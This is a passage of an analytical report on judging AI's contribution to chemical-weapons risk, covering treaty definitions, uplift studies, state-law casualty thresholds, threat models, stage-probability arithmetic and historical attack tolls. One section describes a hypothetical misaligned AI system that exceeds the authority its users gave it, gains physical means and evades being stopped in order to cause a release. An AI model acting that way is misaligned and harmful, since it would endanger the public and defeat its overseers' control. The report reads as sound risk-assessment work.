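# AI and chemical weapons: judging the risk of mass casualties from misuse and from misaligned systems

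## Chemical weapons, AI assistance and what counts as mass casualties

A chemical weapon is a chemical used to kill or injure people through its toxic properties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), prohibits such weapons. For several years, technology leaders have warned that publicly available AI systems might make these and other weapons easier to develop. A separate worry is that an AI system could itself cause a deadly release while pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Treaties, statutes and studies define the central terms for assessing these risks differently, especially "mass casualties".

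### The Convention and the OPCW

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons much more broadly than the poison-filled bombs and shells that most people picture. Under Article II, in the copy published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals from which people make them) are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". To be exempt, their types and quantities must also fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them temporarily or harm them permanently through its effect on life processes. Much of the literature calls these "chemical agents", a term that can be confused here with "AI agents", which are software systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

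The definition also covers devices designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment designed for use directly with those devices. Each component counts as a chemical weapon on its own, even when stored separately.

According to the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the same substance may be an ordinary industrial good or a chemical weapon, depending on what its holder intends to do with it. Specialists call this rule the general purpose criterion. For instance, states may lawfully hold tear gas for domestic policing, but the same gas becomes a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare. A claim of peaceful intent is not enough, because the principle of consistency also requires the kind and amount of the chemical to suit the peaceful purpose.

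The Convention's Annex on Chemicals also sorts certain substances into three schedules, the first of which covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose. The ban covers any chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including a new one, whether or not it is on a schedule. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, an opinion piece, is therefore wrong about the prohibition when it warns of AI-designed chemicals "beyond the scope of the CWC". But a new substance can be illegal from the start and still be missing from the schedules, which guide routine verification.

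States that possess chemical weapons must destroy them at their own expense while the OPCW verifies the work, according to NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty. Under a parallel regime for industry, states must ensure that toxic chemicals and precursors are used only for peaceful purposes. The OPCW also conducts challenge inspections on request and investigates alleged use of chemical weapons. It relies on a network of designated laboratories to analyse environmental and biomedical samples, and these laboratories must take part in proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), written for a student simulation of the organisation.

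In 2025 a working group of 15 experts studied AI for the OPCW. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that tools which speed up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It also acknowledges that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and proposes more modest roles, such as helping to write certification standards. Assessors can therefore take the definition of a chemical weapon from the Convention, but the rules on when an AI system is too dangerous to release without stronger protection have so far come from developers and legislatures.

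### How chemical harm differs from biological harm

A toxic chemical does not reproduce, so the quantity released sets an upper limit on how many people it can hurt. People may carry contamination to others on their skin or clothing, but this spreads the original material without adding to it.

For an infection that spreads between people, the starting quantity may hardly matter. If every case infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new ones in the tenth round of transmission. Immunity, treatment or public-health measures stop the growth.

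Bounded harm may still be very large, and the contrast does not hold for toxins, which are biological weapons that behave like chemical ones. A toxin is a toxic chemical that a living organism produces, so both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention cover it. Toxins cannot multiply in their victims, so for estimating casualties they belong with chemical weapons.

Developers and legislators nonetheless tend to treat chemical and biological weapons together, often adding radiological and nuclear weapons under the abbreviation CBRN. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, covers help with "a chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" (quoted from AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a Future of Life Institute brief (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024),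 also analyses chemical and biological weapons as one policy problem. Grouping the weapons makes sense in a statute, because the legislature then doesn't have to predict which one an AI system will help with first. Another reason to keep chemical and biological weapons together is that toxins fall into both categories.

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, an unsigned commentary by osint4cbrne, says that people who test AI models looked for danger in biology first because biological weapons could cause more casualties at worst than chemical ones. It also says that OpenAI treats biological and chemical capability as one category and uses biological evaluations as the indicator for the whole category.

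Chemical and biological weapons have different materials and supply chains, so a model could become more useful for one without becoming more useful for the other. If only the chemical risk rose, biological tests would miss it. The commentary reports no measured case of this, so its argument is not evidence that chemical risk has risen unnoticed. Pooling the two can also impose protections on chemistry that only the biological risk justifies. The one large study to compare all four types of weapon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), gives some reason to separate them. In this Amazon-led study, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues confirmed a material benefit from AI only in the radiological part, and they conclude that each type needs its own evaluation.

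### The five stages of a weapons programme

Weapons programmes also differ within themselves, from one stage to the next. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, divide the work into five:

1. research and development
2. acquisition
3. production
4. weaponisation
5. delivery

The division into stages matters because help at one stage may do nothing for the next. Bajema and Zarka argue that today's AI tools act directly only where people have turned some part of the work into data or automated a manual process, which has happened much more in some parts of the work than in others. A claim that a model "helps with chemical weapons" is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing which stage it refers to. Uplift studies also differ in which stages they cover. Gupta and colleagues gave participants the early decisions and asked them to plan the rest, so the scores don't measure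 how well people would have made those decisions themselves.

Historical cases that combine AI with such weapons are scarce, so Bajema and Zarka based their study, sponsored by a US defence agency, on a year of interviews, surveys and a workshop with specialists. They conclude that AI has so far brought incremental rather than revolutionary change, though this is an informed judgement, not a measurement. They also argue that intent remains decisive, because greater capability does not by itself lead anyone to build or use a weapon. Technical testing tends to leave this out.

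### Uplift and baseline

Most of the testing literature is about uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources open to them. The baseline is what the same person could do without the system, which in the studies usually means with ordinary internet search.

In an invented example, 100 novices try to fix a car engine that will not start, using a repair manual and a search engine, and 40 succeed within a day. Of another 100 who also have a chatbot, 55 succeed, so the chatbot's uplift is 15 percentage points. If only 10 in 100 would succeed with no help, comparing the chatbot group with unaided novices would show a gain of 45 points, two thirds of which came from the manual and the search engine.

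Uplift depends on the user's existing skill as well as on the AI system. Trained mechanics, for example, might succeed 98 times in 100 with or without AI help, and so gain nothing from it. A study therefore has to state whom it counts as a non-expert. For the chemical part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. Their results apply to people with that level of training and may not carry over to professionals or to people who have never studied chemistry.

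A good answer from a chatbot does not amount to uplift either. The chatbot may explain the fault as clearly as a master mechanic would, but it adds nothing if a free video explains it equally well. Or the novice may get an excellent repair plan and then strip the first bolt, because part of a mechanic's skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing and find hard to write down. The study by Gupta and colleagues has the same gap between planning and doing. Nobody carried out the plans that participants wrote, so the scores reflect only what experts thought of them. Gupta and colleagues call this the most fundamental limitation of their work.

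SB 53 uses a similar baseline in law. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information provided by a model if substantially similar information is already publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model already gives the same answer, although a researcher might reasonably count existing chatbots as part of the baseline. The exclusion applies only to information, so it is much less clear whether it would cover patient coaching that draws entirely on public material but is fitted to one user's mistakes.

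### Misuse and misaligned systems

Misuse means intentionally using an AI system to cause harm. The OPCW's working group uses the word more loosely, for cases caused by a lack of awareness or expertise, or by too much trust in automated outputs. Those cases matter for chemical safety but are better called accidents, because they call for a different response. A more reliable model or a clearer warning could help a hobbyist who would otherwise follow a mistaken answer and fill a garage with fumes, but someone trying to poison people has to be stopped.

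A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If such a system caused a chemical release, there might be no human involved who had a harmful purpose. The Convention's definition depends on purpose, so it suits misuse but applies poorly to this case. Uplift also applies poorly, because it measures the increase in what a person can do, and the open question here is what the system would do by itself. SB 53 reflects this distinction by listing expert-level help with a weapon separately from a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

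### How many casualties are "mass" casualties?

Gupta and colleagues set a minimum of 100 casualties for the scenarios in their study. This was the outcome participants had to plan for, not a prediction, and the criterion does not separate deaths from injuries.

SB 53 uses a lower threshold and a different unit. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. An event could therefore meet the definition without causing any casualties.

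The figure of 50 came out of legislative bargaining, and none of the texts cited here offers a natural boundary at which a casualty count becomes "mass". An earlier California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later Assembly analysis gives it as more than 50. New York's RAISE Act moved in the same direction. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's figure as 100, while the amended text from the New York State Senate has more than 50. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same number and nearly the same words, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions virtually identical. But a separate Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*,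 sets the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more people dead or seriously injured.

The law firm's comparison gives California's threshold as "50+ deaths", but the statute counts deaths and serious injuries together. This is a large omission for chemical weapons, because some of them injure far more people than they kill. The OPCW notes that blister agents cause high casualties but that deaths make up only a small percentage. It is also unclear which injuries count as serious, because SB 53 does not define "serious injury". Under the Convention, a chemical that causes temporary incapacitation qualifies as a toxic chemical, but a person who is ill for a day and then recovers may well not count under the statute.

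Suppose a chemical release kills 12 people, seriously injures 45 and makes another 400 briefly ill. Whether it counts as a mass-casualty event depends on the definition of mass casualties.

| Rule | Count | Does the event qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 100 casualties, with every injury included | 457 | Yes |
| At least 100 deaths and serious injuries | 57 | No |
| More than 50 deaths and serious injuries | 57 | Yes |
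| More than 50 deaths | 12 | No |

A forecast that "AI could contribute to a mass-casualty chemical attack" may therefore be true under one of these rules and false under another, even when people agree about the chemistry and the AI. Estimates that count the dead, the seriously injured and the briefly ill separately avoid this problem, because readers can apply whichever rule their decision requires.

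## Listing the ways an AI system could contribute

An AI system could contribute to a chemical attack by teaching a beginner, saving a skilled team time, or doing part of the work itself. It could also cause a release that no human wanted. These threat models differ in who wants the harm and who carries out the steps that lead to it.

| Threat model | Who wants the harm? | Who carries out the steps? |
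|---|---|---|
| A non-expert asks a model for help | A person with little relevant training | The same person |
| A trained or state-backed team works faster | A skilled group or a government | The team, using AI tools |
| A person directs an AI agent | A person, who may or may not be skilled | Largely the AI agent |
| A system acts towards harm nobody asked for | No human | The AI system, perhaps through people who do not know its purpose |

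These categories can overlap, since someone who begins by asking an AI system for advice may later hand over whole tasks. An assessor still has to decide which threat model a piece of evidence concerns. For instance, a trial with first-year students cannot show how much time an AI model saves a professional chemist.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) argues that developers routinely test models without making clear what kind of attacker they have in mind. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. Evaluators would fix these before testing, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial. The attributes also capture differences that the table leaves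 out, because a "trained team" could be three people with a few months or a government programme with a decade.

### A non-expert who asks a model for help

For a model to make a non-expert dangerous, the person must already intend harm, and the model must provide help that an internet search would not. The help must be accurate, or the person must be able to spot the mistakes. The person must then carry out the physical work at every stage of the programme, not only the one where the model is strongest.

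Mistakes matter more here than in the other cases. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (2025), a review of AI in chemistry, warns that models sometimes describe chemical reactions that do not exist or give false safety instructions. A professional may notice these errors, but a beginner has little to check the answer against.

The most useful evidence would be an uplift trial, which compares people with and without the model on harmless tasks that need the same kind of practical skill. If those with the model do no better, that counts against this threat model, but only for AI models no stronger than the one tested. A high score on a chemistry exam is weaker evidence, because this kind of help requires much more than knowing chemistry.

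### A trained or state-backed team that works faster

A skilled team can already do much of the work, so AI helps only if it eases whatever is holding the team back, such as a lack of time, staff or knowledge of a neighbouring discipline. Bajema and Zarka therefore ask what problem AI would solve. They argue that for many established chemical weapons, existing methods work well enough that there is little reason to innovate. They call the possible gain for capable groups "raising the ceiling" and reserve "uplift" for novices. The broader definition used here counts both as uplift, measured from different baselines.

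Governments, unlike most groups, can also pay for their own models, gather specialised data and hire people to interpret the results, so safeguards on a public chatbot may not affect them. But they have to get AI specialists and chemists to work together, and Bajema and Zarka note that teams rarely have both skills.

Trials that timed professional chemists on legitimate work would provide evidence about this threat model. So would intelligence about real programmes, but outsiders can see little of it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, finds that AI is lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons for experts as well as novices. It adds that key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks remains confidential.

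Developers' own tests have not settled the matter either. According to Zhang, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction, which is a weaker claim than finding that the model does help them. Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Developers may therefore reach opposite decisions from the same results, depending on whether they wait for proof of danger or proof of safety.

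### A person who directs an AI agent

Here the human supplies the purpose and the AI agent works out most of the steps. The agent would have to accept the task, plan over a long period, recover from its own errors and have some way to get physical work done. Without one, the person would still have to do that work, and the case would be much more like that of the non-expert with a chatbot.

The OPCW's working group on AI says that agents can now pursue broad objectives for long periods, try several strategies in parallel and find solutions with little hands-on guidance. The group is describing legitimate research, but these abilities also matter for misuse. A non-expert who asks for advice must at least know what to ask next, and an agent could remove that requirement. Automated laboratories might also replace some manual skill, although their usefulness to an attacker needs its own assessment.

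Evaluators can measure how often agents finish long, harmless chemistry projects, how often a human has to step in, and whether failures occur in planning or in the laboratory. They can also test how reliably agents refuse harmful work. Records of who ordered what from companies that offer remote laboratory services are another kind of evidence. The OPCW group expects signs of misuse to appear increasingly in such digital activity, and warns that tracking purchases of chemicals and equipment may give incomplete information.

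### A system that acts towards harm nobody asked for

This threat model requires an AI system that is misaligned and has aims that a mass-casualty release would serve. The system would also need enough skill to act without expert direction, access to physical means or to people who would act for it, and the ability to avoid being stopped. Whether AI systems could come to have such aims is a separate question.

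Relevant evidence would include tests of whether a system exceeds the authority its users gave it, records of real systems doing so, and an inventory of the tools and permissions that deployed systems have. History is less useful here than it is for judging misuse, because if few groups have ever wanted to use chemical weapons, that is some reassurance about people but not about software.

Developers have also worked out this threat model in less detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, describes one company that sets out the conditions for chemical and biological harm but calls loss-of-control scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". The reviewers say the company needs to model them anyway. They also criticise its chemical and biological model for covering a single pathway without explaining why the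 company believes it has considered all the relevant ones.

### What weapons specialists expect

The broadest expert judgement on chemical weapons specifically comes from a year-long study by Bajema and Zarka, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Their survey had about 150 questions on how far AI might help at each stage of a weapons programme over the next five to ten years. Respondents answered the sections that matched their expertise and could skip questions outside it, so each question on chemical weapons received 17 to 34 answers.

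The experts expected AI to have uneven effects across the five stages:

| Stage | Verdict for chemical weapons |
|---|---|
| Research and development | AI can speed up the work, and the experts agreed on this most strongly |
| Acquisition | AI can give some help, but errors and poor data limit it, and materials remain hard to obtain |
| Production | AI can improve efficiency, but the work still needs skill, infrastructure and safe handling |
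| Weaponisation | AI adds less, because this stage depends on hands-on expertise and experiment |
| Delivery | AI can support planning, provided that it has good data |

Bajema and Zarka describe AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", and think its incremental gains may marginally lower the barrier for newcomers to chemical weapons. Their report is not quite consistent about who gains most. They name states with strong expertise and resources in the main text, but people with some background in chemistry in a later table on chemical weapons. Both passages imply that complete beginners gain least. The specialists said in interviews that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably cannot put the answers into practice.

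The experts also think risk analysts tend to overestimate how inventive attackers are, since historically most non-state groups and many governments have kept to methods they already knew. Conventional weapons are usually easier to obtain and control, so attackers have less reason to choose chemical ones.

Only a small group answered the chemical questions, and the report describes their agreement in phrases such as "strong consensus", without percentages. Even if the sample were random, with 25 people and 70% agreeing with a statement, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. But the sample was not random. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the team deliberately favoured specialists who advise or support governments. These specialists know weapons programmes well, but they may share assumptions about them.

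The study also predates the models of 2026, since its report is dated September 2025. Bajema and Zarka warn that their assessment could change quickly, and say that AI could matter at many more stages if it merged with capable robots or came to match human knowledge in every field. Their assessment is better treated as a starting estimate for the technology of 2025 than as a forecast for the full ten years.

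### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The specialists doubt beginners largely because beginners lack tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, argue that safety assessments overrate this barrier. If they are right, developers have been wrong to take comfort in the idea that a model can describe the work but cannot teach anyone to do it.

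Brent and McKelvey first break practical skill into smaller capabilities, which they call "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures. They then claim that people can describe these elements in words, and finally that language models can provide the words. In the preprint, they add that existing tests miss help both to people who already have skills and to non-experts.

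They support this with a case of making explosives, past efforts to document work on viruses, and their own conversations with three models from 2024. In the explosives case, a Norwegian ultranationalist without formal scientific training carried out complex chemical work in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post that summarises the full paper, explains that he learned from online sources and adapted as problems arose. It also reports their claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory procedures for animal viruses. In the conversations, the models gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus.

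The explosives case refutes the strongest version of the barrier, that nobody can do such work without an apprenticeship. But it is a single success, and we don't know how many people tried something comparable and gave up. He also did it more than a decade before ChatGPT, so his case is evidence of what a determined person can do with the internet alone. It cannot show how much a language model would add to that baseline. It might even suggest a smaller uplift, if people like him can manage without one.

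The conversations with models are more recent but cover less of the problem. They show that the models could write accurate guidance, but not that a non-expert could follow it, notice when something had gone wrong and fix it.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, argues that tacit knowledge is more than a collection of unwritten tips, since some of it belongs to individuals who do not know they have it, some to teams and some to organisations. Her main example is a Soviet biological weapon that one institute designed and another site had to produce. The second site had detailed protocols and samples, but it took five years to succeed, and its staff needed the designers to come and work beside them. She adds that a beginner cannot judge whether AI-generated advice is correct,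 and that even correct advice needs adapting to local conditions.

Her example is strong evidence about large programmes that move work between sites, but weaker evidence about a small group that does everything in one place and wants far less. It also predates language models, so it cannot show how much of the five years a good AI adviser might have saved.

The two sides also use the term "tacit knowledge" differently. As the blog post explains, Brent and McKelvey no longer count knowledge as tacit once someone has put it into words. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that much of it can never be put into words and that people can learn it only by working side by side. The dispute is therefore partly about how much knowledge cannot be written down, and only experiments with people doing practical work could answer that.

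Bajema and Zarka's study supports the sceptics and, unlike either of the other arguments, deals directly with chemical weapons. Its experts said that practical skill remains crucial for handling dangerous chemicals. They accepted that AI can record some expert insight and suggest ways to fix problems, but not that it can replace dexterity or judgement. This support is partly circular as a reply to Brent and McKelvey, however, because they argue that the field assumes tacit knowledge matters more than it does. A survey of the field would pick up that assumption along with any real knowledge behind it.

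It is also unclear how well either argument carries over to toxic chemicals. The explosives case is closer because it involved chemistry and one person took the project from idea to use. But the later stages differ between the two kinds of weapon, so success with explosives does not show that the same person would have succeeded with a chemical weapon. The virus conversations are less relevant, since guidance on recovering a virus covers only one part of a biological programme. Chemical weapons cannot reproduce, so the amount produced matters throughout, and those conversations did not test production at scale. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument also may not fully carry over, because part of it concerns how sensitive living organisms are to handling, which need not apply to chemicals.

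On this evidence, tacit knowledge looks like an obstacle that some people can overcome with time and persistence. Nobody has measured how much AI lowers it for chemical work. An assessor should not assume that the chance of success at the practical stages is zero, or that accurate instructions bring it close to one.

### Multiplying the chances of success

The dispute matters so much because a weapons programme has to succeed at every stage. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), a proposed method for AI risk assessment, advises assessors to break a risk into steps, estimate the chance of each, and look for bottlenecks that limit the whole. If the chances at five stages are *p*₁ to *p*₅, the chance of completing all of them is

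*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

This example has five unnamed stages, A to E, with invented chances of 0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4. These stages do not correspond to the five stages of a real programme.

| Change | Calculation | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.3% |
| A rises to 0.95 | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.5% |
| B rises by the same 35 points, to 0.55 | 0.6 × 0.55 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 | 0.8% |
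| Every stage rises by half | 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 2.2% |

A large improvement at stage A adds little, because people were already fairly likely to get through it. Even certain success there would leave the overall chance just under 0.5%. The same gain in percentage points raises the overall chance more at stage B, where most attempts fail. Modest help at every stage has by far the largest effect, because the gains multiply. If the chance of success at each of the five stages rises by a factor of 1.5, the overall chance rises by a factor of about 7.6.

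*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the same point about biological threats, where even very large uplift at the informational stages may barely change the total if the physical stages remain very unlikely to succeed. So the disagreement over tacit knowledge is largely about which row of the table describes AI. Sceptics think a chatbot helps mainly with stages like A, where information is the obstacle. If Brent and McKelvey are right, it helps with all five, and a test of stage A alone would miss most of the increase.

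*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates risk by multiplying the overall chance that an attempt succeeds by the number of attempts each year and the expected harm from a successful one. Intent affects the risk through the number of attempts. With 100 attempts a year, the invented figures give an average of about 0.3 successes without AI and 2.2 with AI help at every stage, and both averages are zero if nobody tries. AI could also change the number of attempts, for example if people who would once have thought the task hopeless decided to try.

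There may also be more than one way to complete a stage. If two independent routes each have a 0.2 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8), or 0.36. An AI system that made the second route available would therefore nearly double the chance of completing the stage without improving the first route.

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives the exact overall chance if each figure is for those who have already passed every earlier stage, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out. But experts who estimate one stage at a time may not be thinking of that group. Multiplying separate estimates assumes that the stages are independent, meaning that success at one has no effect on the chance of success at another.

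Multiplying average success rates can produce a large error. Suppose that 20 of every 100 groups are skilled and have a 60% chance of passing each of two stages, while the other 80 have a 10% chance. The average at each stage is 20%, and multiplying the averages gives 4%. The true figure is 8%, because the groups that pass the first stage are mostly the skilled ones. With five such stages, multiplying the averages gives 0.03%, while the true figure is about 1.6%, almost fifty times higher.

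Other links between stages also change the result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses a similar method for cyberattacks, calls treating each step as a plain success or failure a strong assumption. How well an attacker completes an early step affects later steps. In the example above, if AI raised the chance of success at stage A to 0.95 and the better work there also raised the chance at stage B from 0.2 to 0.3, the overall chance would be 0.7% instead of 0.5%.

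A single outside event can also affect several stages at once, as *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) notes. For example, a police investigation could end a project whatever its chances at the remaining stages. Relying on one AI system throughout also links the stages, because the system's reliability at one stage, or its misinterpretation of the task, may carry over to the others.

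Assessors rarely have the data to estimate these connections. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists scarce historical records and the difficulty of modelling dependencies among the main obstacles to quantifying AI risk. Assessors can at least avoid the averaging error by making separate estimates for non-experts, trained teams and people who direct AI agents, with each probability conditional on success at the earlier steps. A system that acts on its own aims needs a different chain of estimates, because the first step is the chance that such aims arise.

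## Estimating how many people could be harmed, and how fast

Multiplying the chances at each stage of a weapons programme gives the chance that an attempt succeeds. To judge the risk, an assessor also needs to estimate how many people a successful attack would harm. The evidence comes from a few past releases, and estimates of the toll from a single release can differ by a factor of five.

### The casualty record

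The table gives commonly cited figures for a war, four attacks and an industrial accident.

| Release | Deaths | Injured or treated |
|---|---|---|
| First World War, 1915–1918 | About 90,000 | About 1.2 million |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 (accident) | 2,259 to more than 15,000 | More than 550,000 |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | 3,200 to 5,000 | 7,000 to 10,000 |
| Matsumoto, Japan, 1994 | 7 or 8 | 140 to about 660 |
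| Tokyo, Japan, 1995 | 12 to 14 | More than 5,000 |
| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | 281 to 1,429 | About 3,600 at three hospitals |

The First World War figures cover more than three years of fighting on several fronts, so they are not comparable with those from a single incident. About 7% of the casualties died, but this share is uncertain because the usual estimate attributes more than half of the deaths to the Russian army, whose records are poor.

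Iraqi forces attacked the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed mostly civilians. The lower death toll is close to the number of victims researchers could identify by name, while the higher one is an estimate for the whole town. At Ghouta, near Damascus, French intelligence verified at least 281 deaths, and the US government estimated 1,429. Investigators often cannot reach the site of an attack during a war. One study included in *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*, a review of emergency treatment, had to count Syrian casualties from YouTube footage and found 130.

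In the Bhopal disaster, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant. Officials first counted 2,259 deaths, the state government later confirmed 3,787, and campaigners put the toll over the following decades above 15,000. In 2006 the Indian government counted 558,125 injuries, but classed only about 3,900 as severe and permanently disabling. Bhopal shows that a single chemical release can kill thousands of people. But the gas came from a working industrial plant, so the disaster is poor evidence of what a group could achieve with a weapon of its own.

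No known attack by a non-state group comes close to the worst of these events. Known deaths from all non-state chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks between 1990 and 2024 total 546, according to *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a summary of data from START, the University of Maryland's terrorism research centre. The Halabja attack alone killed at least five times as many people. An assessor who uses state attacks to estimate what a small group could do with AI help therefore assumes the help would close most of this gap.

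### Why the counts differ

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The Tokyo attack is unusually well documented, but its toll ranges from 12 people to more than 6,000, depending on what is counted.

| What the figure counts | People |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 12, 13 or 14 |
| Severely poisoned patients | 54 |
| Moderately poisoned patients | 984 |
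| People who sought medical attention | More than 5,000 |
| Injured people who received victims' benefits | More than 5,800 |
| People who filed an injury report with the police | 6,226 |

The clinical figures come from *What lessons can we learn from the Japanese sarin attacks*, a medical review. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, bases its figure on benefit payments. *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, a ten-year health study, gives the police count. People entered each record for different reasons. Someone with sore eyes might see a doctor once and never contact the police, while someone whose symptoms appeared later might contact the police but never see a doctor.

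Most of those who went to hospital were not badly hurt. *Sarin Poisoning on Tokyo Subway*, by Ohbu, Yamashina and colleagues, describes 641 victims who came to St Luke's International Hospital on the day of the attack. Five arrived in cardiac or respiratory arrest, and two of them died. Another 106 stayed in hospital with mild to moderate symptoms. The other 530, or 83%, had only mild symptoms.

Whether the Tokyo attack qualifies as a mass-casualty event depends on which casualties are counted. If "serious injury" means severe poisoning, the 54 severe cases exceed California's threshold of more than 50 deaths and serious injuries. The attack would miss a threshold of 100 unless moderate poisoning also counted, and it would fall far short of a threshold of more than 50 deaths.

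The reported number of deaths depends partly on when the source appeared, because some victims live for years before dying of their injuries. The medical review gives 12, the police figure is 13, and *Ex-ER Doctor Recalls Fear Treating Victims in 1995 Sarin Attack*, a Jiji Press article published for the thirtieth anniversary, gives 14. *Luck Played Role in Aid for Victims*, a *Los Angeles Times* report, describes a woman who was still on life support nine months after the Matsumoto attack, although the medical review reports that every patient admitted to hospital there recovered.

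Injury counts for Matsumoto vary even more. The Public Security Intelligence Agency gives 140, from criminal trial records. *Gaps in Prehospital Care* reports that 272 people were treated on the day of the attack. *Sarin poisoning in Matsumoto, Japan* (Morita, Yanagisawa and colleagues, 1995) estimates that about 600 residents and rescuers were poisoned, 58 of whom were admitted to hospital. The trial figure may be the lowest because a court needs evidence for each victim.

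### What Aum Shinrikyo can and cannot show

Aum is the main case of a non-state group that built a chemical weapons programme and caused mass casualties with it. It had far more resources than most such groups. One of its leaders estimated its wealth in 1995 at about $1.5 billion, and it had perhaps 20,000 to 40,000 members worldwide. It recruited scientists and engineers, owned businesses and worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years. In threat-model terms, it was a trained team rather than a group of non-experts.

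Aum's leader preached that a world war was coming and that only his followers would survive, and the group wanted political power over Japan. Its two sarin attacks killed about 20 people. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), a review of US strategy, lists 28 chemical incidents involving Aum, 16 of which reached the point of use, so even a rich and persistent group caused few deaths in most of its attempts. The gap between aims and results looks smaller for the Tokyo attack alone, because the cult wanted to disrupt the police, who it knew were about to raid its premises.

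The Aum case shows that a non-government group can cause mass casualties with chemical weapons. It also shows that a group with money, scientists and several years to work may still fail to kill thousands. But it cannot establish how often a similar group would succeed, because there has been no series of similar groups to compare. Analysts also study Aum because it partly succeeded, and comparable groups that gave up early may have left no public record.

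Much of the detailed knowledge about the cult comes from a multi-year project by the US security think tank CNAS (2011). Its researchers interviewed and corresponded with former leaders, so the account has an unusual amount of inside information, but it also depends on the memories of people with reasons to portray themselves in a particular way.

NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a later study of the cult's biological work, finds that Aum met obstacles other groups would face too, but that its own bungling seems to have mattered just as much, so a more competent group might do better. The same caution applies to its chemical attacks. An assessor who treats Aum's toll as the most that a non-state group could cause will underestimate the harm a more capable group could do. An assessor who assumes that the next group will be free of Aum's faults makes the opposite mistake, because secretive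 groups under police pressure may often be badly run.

Early analysts of the 1995 Tokyo attack expected more like it. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism*, written soon afterwards, argued that the attack had weakened a psychological taboo and raised the prospect of further large attacks. The ten-year health study still calls it the largest terrorist attack on civilians with a military nerve agent in modern times. No larger one has followed in three decades, which is evidence against that early expectation, but weaker evidence about groups with tools that nobody had in 1995.

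### What databases of attempts show

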